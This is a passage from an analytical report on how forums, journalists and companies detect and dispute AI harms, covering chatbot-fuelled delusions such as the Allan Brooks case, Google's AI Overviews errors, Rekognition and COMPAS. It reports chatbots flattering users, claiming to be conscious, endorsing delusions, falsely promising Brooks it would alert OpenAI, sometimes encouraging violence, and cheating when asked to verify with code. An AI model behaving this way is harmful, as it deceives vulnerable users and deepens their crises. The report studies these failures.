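On 3 July 2026 the forum replaced these notices with automatic labels. A commercial detector called Pangram scores each post, and the site labels it partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or gives it no label. The moderators set the thresholds so that a post with a little AI text often gets no label. Authors can see their label by saving a draft, and can dispute it by email or by reporting their own post. The moderators said Pangram had been very accurate when they used it to check disclosures, but they gave no figures.

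A wrong label does less damage than a wrong rejection because the post stays up. The author still loses readers, since people on both forums say they skip text marked as AI-written. The EA Forum encourages authors to quote chatbots when discussing how they behave, but doesn't say in its policy that the detector ignores quotations. The pharmacist's audit might therefore get a label because of the chatbot answers the pharmacist was criticising.

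### Awakened chatbots and false breakthroughs

In July 2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were presenting themselves as case studies. Each believed they had discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which they had prompted the chatbot to play an AI that was becoming aware. Raemon later corrected the figure to about eight a day in the previous month, up from an average of less than one.

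Chatbots probably sent some of these people to LessWrong. Another user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post such material, and all of them suggested the site. The number of posts there therefore can't be scaled up to estimate how common these beliefs were elsewhere.

Raemon had asked for something that might talk these authors out of their beliefs, and *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* soon appeared in response. It describes typical signs, such as a chatbot that names itself "Nova" or tells the user that they are the first to understand it. The guide attributes this partly to training on people's ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. Such training makes chatbots good at working out what a user wants and providing it. A chatbot will claim to have become conscious if a user asks leading questions about consciousness, and will praise the ideas of a user who hopes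 to be a great researcher. A research paper written with such an assistant will read the same whether the idea is valuable or nonsense, and experienced readers have seen so many worthless ones that they stop at the first signs of AI prose.

A commenter from AE Studio, a company that studies AI consciousness, objected that nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, so it was too early to attribute all these reports to delusion. The guide's author agreed that this is unknown but defended a narrower claim, that a special conversation with a particular user almost certainly doesn't make a chatbot conscious.

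A companion guide from September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, proposes three checks for people who think they have made such a breakthrough. They first give the work to a different chatbot, with its memory off, without saying whose work it is. They then state a testable, quantitative hypothesis, publicly record its predictions and run an experiment. If the idea survives, they post a short summary with the data. According to the guide, AI involvement is not in itself a reason to reject an idea.

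One commenter thought the second check was too strict because observational studies are also science. The objection matters for reports of harm because most of them start as observations. Maxwell, for example, saw a chatbot giving diet advice and had no hypothesis to record in advance. The guide's author replied that if the guide mentioned exceptions, people who had been fooled would assume the exceptions applied to them.

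By early 2026 Raemon was seeing fewer posts about supposedly awakened chatbots and more that looked like real experiments on how AI models work internally. The posters often said that they weren't experts but had done their best to check the work. The moderators could not agree whether some of this research was legitimate. A little later, a few newcomers wrote that Claude had asked them to help it contact its creators. Raemon thought this was still role-play but expected that a future case might be real, and a genuine report would at first look much like the false ones.

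### Poor research that may be evidence of harm

When moderators reject a post about an awakened chatbot, the research is usually poor enough to justify it. But the post may also be evidence that a chatbot has harmed its author, who may not see it that way. The first guide quotes a Reddit user with no history of mental illness who spent about a week and a half in psychosis after treating a chatbot as conscious. The user ended up in a mental health facility and took months to recover. This account resembles the crises The New York Times later identified.

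No single post can show this, because its author may be ill or just mistaken and flattered, and a moderator can't tell which from the text. The increase from less than one such post a day to about eight is better evidence, and only someone who sees the whole queue can notice it. Raemon's count was in effect an outside finding about chatbots, even though the posts themselves were worthless as research. It had an obvious weakness, because chatbots were recommending the site, but it still gave the companies a reason to look at their own data.

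404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that in 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate, a Reddit community that favours AI, quietly banned more than 100 such users. The moderators called them "schizoposters" and blamed chatbots for reinforcing unstable personalities. Their announcement made the problem public, but quiet bans, unlike listed rejections, leave no public records for outsiders to count or reread.

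LessWrong's openness also causes harm, because its list displays the writing of people who may be unwell. The forum could reduce this harm by hiding the usernames on such posts while still counting the posts. A user suggested sending the people who wrote on Claude's behalf to a separate site, where researchers could study their posts, but Raemon feared that these people would reinforce one another's misunderstandings.

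### What a filter loses

Suppose a forum gets 200 posts a day from first-time posters, 4 of which contain a real finding about an AI harm (these figures are invented). Its filter removes 95% of the 196 other posts and 25% of the 4 with real findings. About 10 of the 196 get through, along with 3 of the real findings, and 1 real finding is lost.

The filter has helped readers by raising the share of posts with a real finding from 2% to about 23%. But every day it also rejects one real finding, among about 187 rejected posts. A critic who reread 100 of those posts at random would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding it.

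A 25% loss can also affect some groups of writers much more than others. Over 100 days the forum would receive 400 real findings. Suppose 240 came from native English speakers writing unaided, 80 from non-native speakers writing unaided, and 80 from people who drafted with AI. The next table, which also uses invented figures, compares the original filter with a stricter detector and with moderators who ignore AI style and judge only the content.

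| Filter | Weak posts let through | Real findings let through | Lost: native, unaided (of 240) | Lost: non-native, unaided (of 80) | Lost: drafted with AI (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 980 | 300 | 24 | 16 | 60 |
| Stricter detector | 392 | 260 | 36 | 32 | 72 |
| Content only | 2,940 | 360 | 24 | 8 | 8 |

The stricter detector would please readers, because 40% of the posts they see would then contain a real finding. But it would lose 40 more findings than the original filter and reject twice as many by non-native speakers who used no AI. The table assumes that a detector more often mistakes their writing for a model's, perhaps because they rely on safe, predictable phrasing. Native speakers may have the same problem. One new LessWrong user complained that two other detectors had given scores of 55% to 70% to three papers written entirely without AI.

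Even a perfect detector would reject all 80 AI-drafted findings if their authors had not marked the AI text, because AI did write the words. People who can't easily write good English are probably overrepresented among these authors. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* advises them to let AI correct only obvious typos, because LessWrong's readers will forgive broken English more readily than AI prose. That advice is useful for getting past the filter, but it is hardest to follow for the people who find English most difficult. One user who scored over 90 on the TOEFL, an English test, said it was very hard for non-native speakers to write to LessWrong's standard without sounding like an AI.

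Judging only the content loses the fewest findings but takes the most work. If each post took three minutes to read, 200 a day would take 10 hours, and readers would still go through about eight weak posts for every real one. It would take less time to ask newcomers whether their post reports harm from a system already in use, and have a person read the post if they say yes, whatever the detector's score. If 10 of the 200 said yes, reading their posts would take half an hour a day. The number would probably rise once people learned that saying yes got them a human reader.

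## How journalists check and spread a finding

Unlike forum moderators, reporters can ask a finder for the complete record, spend weeks reading it, show it to specialists and press the company for an answer. They can also publish a correction if they get something wrong. These steps can establish a good deal about what a system did, but much less about what it caused. Reporting on people who lost touch with reality while talking to chatbots shows these strengths and limits most clearly.

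### Reddit posts and the Human Line Project

In spring 2025, people began writing on Reddit about partners and relatives who thought ChatGPT was conscious or had given them a mission. Rolling Stone reported on these posts in early May. In June, Kashmir Hill of The New York Times described users whom the chatbot had drawn into delusions. Longreads (2025) quotes the chatbot telling one of them, a Mr. Torres with no relevant history of mental illness, that the world had been an attempt to contain him and that he was now waking up.

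Newsrooms treat a post like this as a tip. It shows only that someone claims something happened, and it gives the reporter a person to call. Several similar posts justify more work, but they may not be independent, since later posters may have read the earlier ones.

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, was collecting cases before most reporters were. He started in March 2025, while his uncle was in hospital, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. The policymakers, lawyers and academics he approached had no proper research for him. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) reports that he then searched Reddit and privately messaged about 25 people in the first week. About 10 replied, and their stories included six deaths or hospital stays. These cases are alarming, but they can't be used to estimate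 how common such harm is, because Brisson chose people who had already described something terrible.

His group, the Human Line Project, now runs a support forum and sends out questionnaires about lost jobs, hospital stays and beliefs about AI. Published figures for its size differ, partly because they count different things. NPR gives about 200 members, and an AFP report in Daily Sabah gives 300. The Logic reports that the group has helped 357 people, and Audience Intelligence, citing the BBC, reports 414 documented cases.

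The group also introduces members to reporters and researchers. This saves a newsroom months of searching, but several apparently separate stories may then draw on the same few people. Coverage also brings in new cases. James, a man in New York State, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. A few paragraphs into a Times article about someone else, he realised that the same thing had happened to him, and he contacted the group. The article probably did him a lot of good, but the number of known cases will rise with publicity even if the number of people harmed stays the same.

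### The Allan Brooks transcript

The article James read was about Allan Brooks, the corporate recruiter near Toronto who received ChatGPT's false promise to alert OpenAI. Times reporters contacted Brooks after he commented on Reddit about his experience. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints their August 2025 investigation.

In May, Brooks had asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over 21 days and about 300 hours, their conversation grew into a supposed new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. At the chatbot's urging, he wrote to security agencies to warn them. He then described the work to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to 0%, and he stopped believing in it.

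Brooks gave the reporters a full export of his conversations, in which he had written 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. They read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to summarise the material day by day, and wrote code to check their statistics. A full export is much stronger evidence than screenshots, because whoever chooses the screenshots can leave out the prompts that led to the replies. The reporters could have seen if Brooks had asked ChatGPT to act out a thriller, but they found that he had asked for a reality check more than 50 times and that ChatGPT had reassured him every time.

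The transcript also let outsiders test Sam Altman's general statement that OpenAI tries to cut off conversations that go down a rabbit hole, or suggests that the user think differently. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford who read hundreds of pages of the transcript, saw no sign of this.

A transcript shows what each side wrote and in what order, but it can't show what caused a breakdown because it leaves out most of the person's life. Brooks was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual. Vasan thought he had shown signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and pointed out that cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks answered that he had smoked for decades without trouble. His therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The two had different evidence, since Vasan worked from the messages and the therapist first saw Brooks in July, after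 the delusion had ended.

Outside experts are more useful when the record contains everything they need. The mathematician Terence Tao could judge Brooks's formulas and ChatGPT's programs by reading them, and neither persuaded him. He saw technical terms mixed up with their everyday meanings, and said that a chatbot asked to verify something with code will often cheat.

The reporters tested whether other chatbots would have behaved differently by giving excerpts from the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asking for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks's beliefs much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. This shows that they would continue an existing delusion, but not that they would have started one. Attempts to reproduce a chatbot's behavior can also easily mislead. Gemini dismissed the theory when Brooks presented it in a new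 conversation but went along with it when the reporters supplied the earlier messages.

The reporters used the API, which let them rebuild earlier turns of the dialogue, but Brooks had used the ordinary app. A newsroom's API test may therefore miss whatever the app adds, such as memory of earlier chats. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of 56 conversations of 20 turns each, compares the API with the app directly because researchers almost never test the interfaces people use.

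Before publication, the reporters sent parts of the transcript to OpenAI. This right of reply lets a company correct errors and supply facts that only it has. In its printed response, OpenAI did not dispute the transcript and said it was working on "getting scenarios like role play right" and on the model's behaviour generally. That week it also announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. No transcript can confirm OpenAI's statement that it designs ChatGPT to bring users back and not to keep them talking for hours. The Times disclosed in the article that it was suing OpenAI over copyright, and suspicious readers can use the article's note on methods to judge the work despite that conflict.

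### Steven Adler's analysis

A complete transcript also allows someone else to check the reporters' reading. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied Brooks's entire conversation. Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, reports that Adler applied classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that OpenAI had helped to develop. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work. The 85% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate in ordinary conversations, where a chatbot may also agree with most of what people say.

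Adler couldn't tell from the transcript alone that ChatGPT's promise to alert OpenAI was false. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, the promise was so convincing that Adler, who had spent four years at the company, asked OpenAI whether the chatbot had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

Brooks had sent OpenAI's support staff detailed reports with excerpts. Most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, including advice on how to personalise ChatGPT, but one agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". When Fortune asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI said that they concerned an earlier version and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to distress. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the company handled Brooks's reports properly.

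### OpenAI's estimates in people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, put the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%. The company was then reporting 800 million weekly users, which gives the figure of 560,000 users a week.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
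|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows add up to 2.96 million, but some people appear in more than one, so the true total of flagged users is between 1.2 million and 2.96 million.

OpenAI warns that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms. If its software wrongly flagged one user in every 2,000, false alarms would account for 400,000 of the 560,000 people in the first row. The estimate could also be too low, because OpenAI classes isolated delusions as a less severe signal and says it began with psychosis and mania. If Brooks's therapist was right about him, someone like Brooks might not be counted.

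These figures also cover people who showed signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT made them ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, or about 2.7 million people in a group of 800 million. So ChatGPT would have hundreds of thousands of users with signs of psychosis even if it had never harmed anyone. News reports often blur the distinction between having an illness and being made ill by ChatGPT. The Logic, for instance, called the Human Line's cases a small sample of the hundreds of thousands in OpenAI's data, as though both were counts of the same thing.

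OpenAI reported that its October update had cut ChatGPT's unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by an estimated 65%, but it did not give the starting rate. Without that rate, outsiders can't work out how many people received bad replies or how much harm ChatGPT was doing. On a test of deliberately hard cases, the updated GPT-5 gave acceptable answers 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the version released in August. The clinicians who graded some of the responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which makes the apparent improvement less certain. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Adler responded in the Times the next day, arguing that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them.

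### Patient records and chat logs

Until 2026, most published evidence came from the press or from single cases. A review in Psychiatric Times (August 2025) searched news media as well as academic databases and described its evidence as "necessarily anecdotal". If a doctor cited the review and a reporter then quoted the doctor, both could have been relying on the same newspaper story.

After noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched a more independent source, the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. Their study appeared in JAMA Psychiatry in October 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that such cases were rare overall. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, adds that 61% of the cases were in people having their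 first episode of psychosis.

Medical records miss cases in which nobody asked about chatbots. They may also exaggerate the role of first episodes, because clinicians probably ask a new patient more questions than they ask someone they have treated for years. Still, Vanderbilt's patients did not enter the study by answering a call for stories about AI, which is an advantage over the Human Line's collection.

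Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, looked closely at far fewer people. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and used a language model to label each message with whichever of 28 features applied. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. After a message in which either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to bring it up.

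The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, and the researchers dropped logs that showed no delusions. So the finding that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient is weak evidence of how common this is among other users. The sample also overlaps with the press coverage. The Human Line referred 12 of the 19 cases, according to The Logic, and some participants had already appeared in prominent news stories.

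The automatic labels needed checking too. The model flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and the researchers confirmed only 82 of them. The paper also gives two figures for how often the chatbots then encouraged or facilitated violence, 17% in one place and a third in another. The 17% is probably a mistake, since 16.7% is how often they discouraged it. A reporter who used the lower figure would have understated one of the study's most serious findings by about half.

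### Causes, prior illness and the name

Sceptics can point out that machines have long appeared in delusions. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Someone who becomes psychotic in 2025 may fix on a chatbot simply because it is the technology at hand. The neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak accepts the history but told the Pulitzer Center that for the first time delusions are happening "with the machines". Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to a patient's beliefs with new details and encouragement.

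Prior illness and drugs are often plausible alternative causes. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers these cases rare and more likely in people who were already ill, though not limited to them. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. But the chatbot also appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it could have seriously harmed him without starting the episode. Vasan made a similar argument about Brooks, calling ChatGPT an accelerant that turned a small spark into a fire. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities act together with a chatbot's flattery and made-up claims. This fits the cases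 but is still a hypothesis.

The Vanderbilt result weakens the claim that chatbots affect only people with a known psychotic illness, but it doesn't prove that they cause first episodes. First episodes usually begin in early adulthood, and young adults use chatbots heavily, so many new patients would have been talking to one anyway. Better evidence would come from following similar people with different levels of use, or from checking whether new cases fell after a company changed its model. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* reports that researchers at MIT, who had no privileged access to company data, tried to map how breakdowns might unfold by simulating them. Simulations can show what a chatbot says to an invented user in distress, but not what happens to a real user.

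The sceptics' best point is selection bias, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to join a support group for those it harmed. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* complained that writers often mention suicides linked to chatbots but never mention a peer-reviewed study in which 3% of users said, without being asked, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. Those reports are also self-selected and rely on memory, and the study's data came from 2021, before ChatGPT. But newspaper readers trying to judge whether chatbots do more harm than good will have seen much less about the people chatbots helped.

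The term "AI psychosis" makes all these disputes harder to settle. It isn't a formal diagnosis, and it suggests both an illness and its cause. Psychosis usually involves hallucinations or disorganised thinking as well as false beliefs, but many of the people in these stories had only false beliefs. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom and leaves the diagnosis open. Headlines tend to drop such distinctions. In *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, Harrison Dupré (2026) writes that a research paper linked heavy chatbot use to severe outcomes, while the article's headline says that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing" serious harm.

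### Google's AI Overviews and the forged screenshots

In the delusion cases, reporters had good evidence of what the chatbot said but argued about what it did to people. In May 2024, Google began showing AI Overviews, answers written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. Within days users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers, including one that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on and another that advised eating at least one small rock a day. The harm was obvious if the screenshots were real, so the problem for reporters was authenticating them.

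Both screenshots were genuine. The glue came from an old Reddit joke, and the rocks came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion that a geological software company had reposted. Other screenshots were forged, including one in which Google appeared to tell a depressed user that a Reddit commenter suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. The New York Times repeated that one, then published a correction saying that, according to Google, the result was fake.

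Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, conceded in a blog post on 30 May that some answers had been odd, inaccurate or unhelpful, and that the system had misread satire and given too much weight to forum posts. Google limited both kinds of source and made more than a dozen other changes. But she said many widely shared screenshots were fake, and that the dangerous answers about depression, smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. She also argued that people had typed nonsensical searches to provoke errors, and that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat until the screenshots spread.

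In defending the feature, she said Google had found a breach of its content policies in fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. This was Google's own count, and it doesn't measure how often the answers were wrong, because an answer can be false without breaking a content policy.

Anyone can forge such a screenshot in about a minute by using a web browser's built-in tools to rewrite the text on a page and then capturing the screen. The image is a real capture of an altered page, so examining its pixels will probably not reveal the forgery. Reid advised people to run the search themselves, which is a good start. But failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that the screenshot was forged, because the answers varied from one attempt to the next and The Verge reported at the time that Google was removing embarrassing ones by hand.

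Checking where an answer came from works better. The Reddit joke about glue existed, with wording close to Google's, and so did the article about rocks. A reporter can also trace the earliest copy of a screenshot and ask whoever posted it for a screen recording and the exact search, or look for other people who got the same result independently. Google can check its own records, but outsiders have to take its word for what they show. If none of this settles the matter, a newsroom can still report the confirmed errors and leave the doubtful one out. The Times would have lost little by leaving out the forged answer, because the glue and rocks answers were enough to show the problem. The forgery helped Google more than its critics, since the company could truthfully deny having produced that answer.

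### Are journalists' audits the most effective?

Some newsrooms check other people's findings and also run their own external audits, as ProPublica did with the COMPAS risk score in 2016. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) compared audits by academics, journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultants, and judged the journalists' audits the most effective. They credited these audits with regulatory action, lawsuits, changes to the audited systems and new research, but found that the effects of academic audits were often unclear.

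The comparison is uneven, though. For academia, the reviewers gathered 341 studies from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, including many that few people outside the field would have read. For journalism and the other groups, they picked established organisations and particular cases as examples. As a result, some of the best-known journalism is compared with ordinary academic research. The reviewers also say that journalism's impacts are well documented, whereas the effects of an academic audit may take years to appear. A newsroom that announces every reform following its stories will look more effective than a university department that doesn't record the reforms that follow its research.

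Newsrooms also choose which findings to publish, which can make their work look more effective than academic research. Suppose reporters look into 50 suspected harms, drop 40 because the evidence is dull or incomplete, and publish 10, of which 4 lead to a change. Their success rate is 40% of the stories they published but only 8% of the harms they examined. An academic group that published all 50 results and also saw 4 changes would appear one-fifth as effective. A fair comparison would count every project each group started, but newsrooms rarely disclose the leads they abandon.

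Even in a fair comparison, journalists might get credit for other people's work. Birhane and colleagues observe that academic audits tend to bring the most visible changes when they criticise a company publicly and news outlets, activists or regulators take them up. Johnson and colleagues had a similar impression from their 40 campaigns. Publicity probably makes companies act, but the review gives much less reason to think that journalists are better at finding out what is true.

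### Harms that newsrooms pass over

A strong news story needs a person willing to appear in it. Brooks gave his name and his entire transcript, while James asked NPR to use only his middle name because he feared trouble at work. People who still believe what the chatbot told them won't come forward as victims, and some victims have died. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a family can't open a chat log like hers, it may never suspect that a chatbot was involved.

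Reporters may also prefer subjects with no history of mental illness, because the chatbot then looks more clearly responsible. Torres, Brooks and the Pulitzer Center's main subject all fit that description. One exception is Alex Taylor, who had schizoaffective and bipolar disorders. Police shot him dead in April 2025 after ChatGPT appeared to encourage his delusions. But if the preference is common, newspaper readers will underestimate the risk to people with existing mental illness, who may need the warning most.

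Language and location also affect which harms get attention. Moore and colleagues left eight logs out of their study because the logs were not in English, and most of the famous cases come from North America. Most also involve ChatGPT, which may only reflect its popularity. Milder harms get little attention in any language. OpenAI's estimates for suicidal intent and for emotional attachment were both 1.2 million people a week, but a person who slowly stops seeing friends rarely makes the news.

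Harms that appear only across many cases are the hardest to report. If a formula cuts thousands of care budgets by 3%, journalists have no conversation to print, and the agency that holds the formula and the records can refuse to release them.

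## How companies dispute a finding

Once a finding is in the news, the company usually has to answer it in public. Some companies first issue a flat denial and later withdraw it, as NEDA did over Tessa. Others object more specifically, saying that the testers chose the wrong settings or asked unrealistic questions. These specific objections are useful to outsiders because they are factual claims that someone can check. For example, if Amazon says that a test failed because of one setting, changing that setting should fix the problem.

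| Objection | What the company claims | Check that would settle it | Who can run the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | The product works when customers set it up properly | Repeat the test at the recommended setting, and find out which setting customers use | Anyone with access, plus the customers |
| Version or timing | A newer version fixes the problem, or the feature was not yet live | Date every test, and repeat it on the newer version | Anyone who kept the questions |
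| Access route | The API gives different answers from the app | Put the same questions through both in the same week | Anyone |
| Measure | The testers counted the wrong thing | Calculate both sides' measures from the same data | Anyone with the full data |
| Realism | Real users don't behave like the testers | Grade a random sample of real conversations | Mostly the company |

An objection can also be correct and still leave most of a finding standing.

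### Amazon and the 28 members of Congress

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, tested Rekognition, face recognition software that Amazon was selling to police. For the test, which cost $12.33, the ACLU built a database of 25,000 publicly available arrest photos and searched it for each of the 535 members of Congress. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 of them to someone who had been arrested.

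Rekognition gives each pair of faces a similarity score out of 100 and reports the pairs that score above a threshold. The ACLU had left the threshold at its default of 80. An Amazon spokesperson replied that 80 was acceptable for pictures of hot dogs or chairs, but that the company advised police to use at least 95. A day later Matt Wood, who ran AI products at Amazon's cloud business, said the recommended threshold was 99. He wrote that Amazon had used that threshold to search for the members of Congress in a collection of 850,000 faces and had found no false matches.

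This was the right kind of check, and the larger collection made it a harder test than the ACLU's. But even with no errors in 535 searches, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.56%, or 56 wrong identifications in 10,000 searches, by a standard rule of thumb (3 divided by 535). A higher threshold also makes the software miss more people who are in the database, which gives a police force a reason to lower it again.

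The ACLU could have answered the objection in advance by reporting how many of its 28 false matches scored above 95 or 99, since Rekognition returns a score with every match. Wood's complaint that the group had not published its data or methods in detail was fair. In August 2019 the ACLU ran a similar test on California's 120 state legislators, reported 26 false matches and got much the same reply.

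Of the 28 false matches in the first test, 11 (nearly 40%) were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. If race made no difference, 11 or more of the false matches would be of people of colour only about 1.5% of the time. The arrest photos may explain part of the gap. If Black people were overrepresented in them, more of the photos might resemble Black members of Congress. Whatever its cause, the gap would matter to the people police search for, because police also search collections of arrest photos.

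Amazon's objection also depends on whether police used the threshold it described. In January 2019 the news site Gizmodo reported that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then the only police force known to use Rekognition, neither set nor used one. Deputies who looked at the results may have caught some errors, but that is a different safeguard. Amazon was probably right that a threshold of 99 would remove most of the false matches, but it had much less basis for suggesting that the threshold protected its customers.

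### Amazon's reply to an academic audit

The same month, Amazon had to answer an audit with much stronger credentials. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, published *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a peer-reviewed test of how well commercial software guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Amazon's Rekognition made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misidentified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women.

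Wood replied again with three objections. He said that the audit measured the wrong thing, because guessing gender is a separate function from matching a face to a name, and that the researchers had used an old version of the software. He also pointed again to the 99% threshold, at which Amazon's own searches had produced no false matches.

The first objection is partly right, because an error rate for gender can't be converted into a rate of false matches. Only a direct test of matching would show whether false matches differ by skin colour and sex. Later in 2019 the US agency that benchmarks face recognition found large demographic differences in false matches across many companies' software, but Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for testing. The second objection was plausible, since the audit dated from August 2018 and Amazon had updated the software that November. Amazon said the new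 version showed no significant differences on more than 12,000 images. But Raji and Buolamwini had used different images, so the result doesn't establish that the new version would have done better on theirs.

Academic credentials made little visible difference to Amazon's reply. The same executive answered both audits, disputed their methods and offered an unpublished internal test with a perfect or near-perfect result. Amazon doesn't seem to have changed its standard of proof to suit the critic, although Gieryn's account of boundary-work suggests that a company will. Credentials did help the academic audit find defenders. Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's best-known scientists, signed a letter supporting it and calling on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

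Two replies from one company are weak evidence, and the audits tested different functions, so a comparison between companies is a little more informative. In 2018 Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of gender-classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. Microsoft and IBM worked on the problem in response. When Raji and Buolamwini retested all three, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21% to 2% at Microsoft, from 35% to 17% at IBM and from 35% to 4% at Megvii. The critics had similar credentials in both cases, so the companies probably account for the difference in response. Amazon stopped selling Rekognition to police in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, without accepting either audit.

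### COMPAS and two ways of counting errors

Sometimes both sides accept the same data but disagree about what to calculate from it. COMPAS, a program that some US courts consult on decisions such as bail, scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as higher risk.

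| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Charged again within two years (the base rate) | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Scored higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Scored higher risk and charged again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Scored higher risk and not charged again | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

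ProPublica took the people who were not charged again and calculated what share of them COMPAS had scored as higher risk. This *false positive rate* was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against Black people. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, took the people who had high scores and calculated what share of them were charged again. This *positive predictive value* was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so by this measure a high score predicted a new charge about equally well for both groups.

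Both calculations are correct, and they can disagree because the groups reoffend at different rates. In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in the first and 300 in the second go on to reoffend. In each group, 60% of the reoffenders get high scores, and 60% of the people with high scores reoffend. In the first group, 300 reoffenders get high scores, so 500 people have high scores in total. The other 200 are false positives among the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the second group, 180 of the 300 people with high scores reoffend, so there are 120 false positives among the 700 people who don't reoffend, or 17%. A high score is equally reliable in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one in the first group.

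The general relationship is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the positive predictive value and c is the share of reoffenders who were scored as high risk. For Black defendants in Broward County, p was 0.51, v was 0.63 and c was 0.72, which gives a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the values were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.52, which gives 23%. If p differs between two groups while v and c are the same, the false positive rates have to differ. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in a 2017 paper on the dispute, and Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a closely related result the year before. A court could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but a high score would then indicate a different likelihood of reoffending for each group.

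More testing of COMPAS could not settle this objection, because the two sides disagree about which error matters more. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure, particularly if a high score can keep them in jail before trial. A judge deciding how much weight to give a score needs Northpointe's measure. Northpointe did show that the score was not simply less reliable for Black defendants, but that does not make ProPublica's 45% figure wrong or answer the complaint of the people counted in it.

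Both measures also rely on data that record new charges rather than new crimes. If police were more likely to catch or charge Black people for the same conduct, the true base rates were closer together than they appear in the table, and some of the apparently correct high scores for Black defendants reflect policing as well as behaviour.

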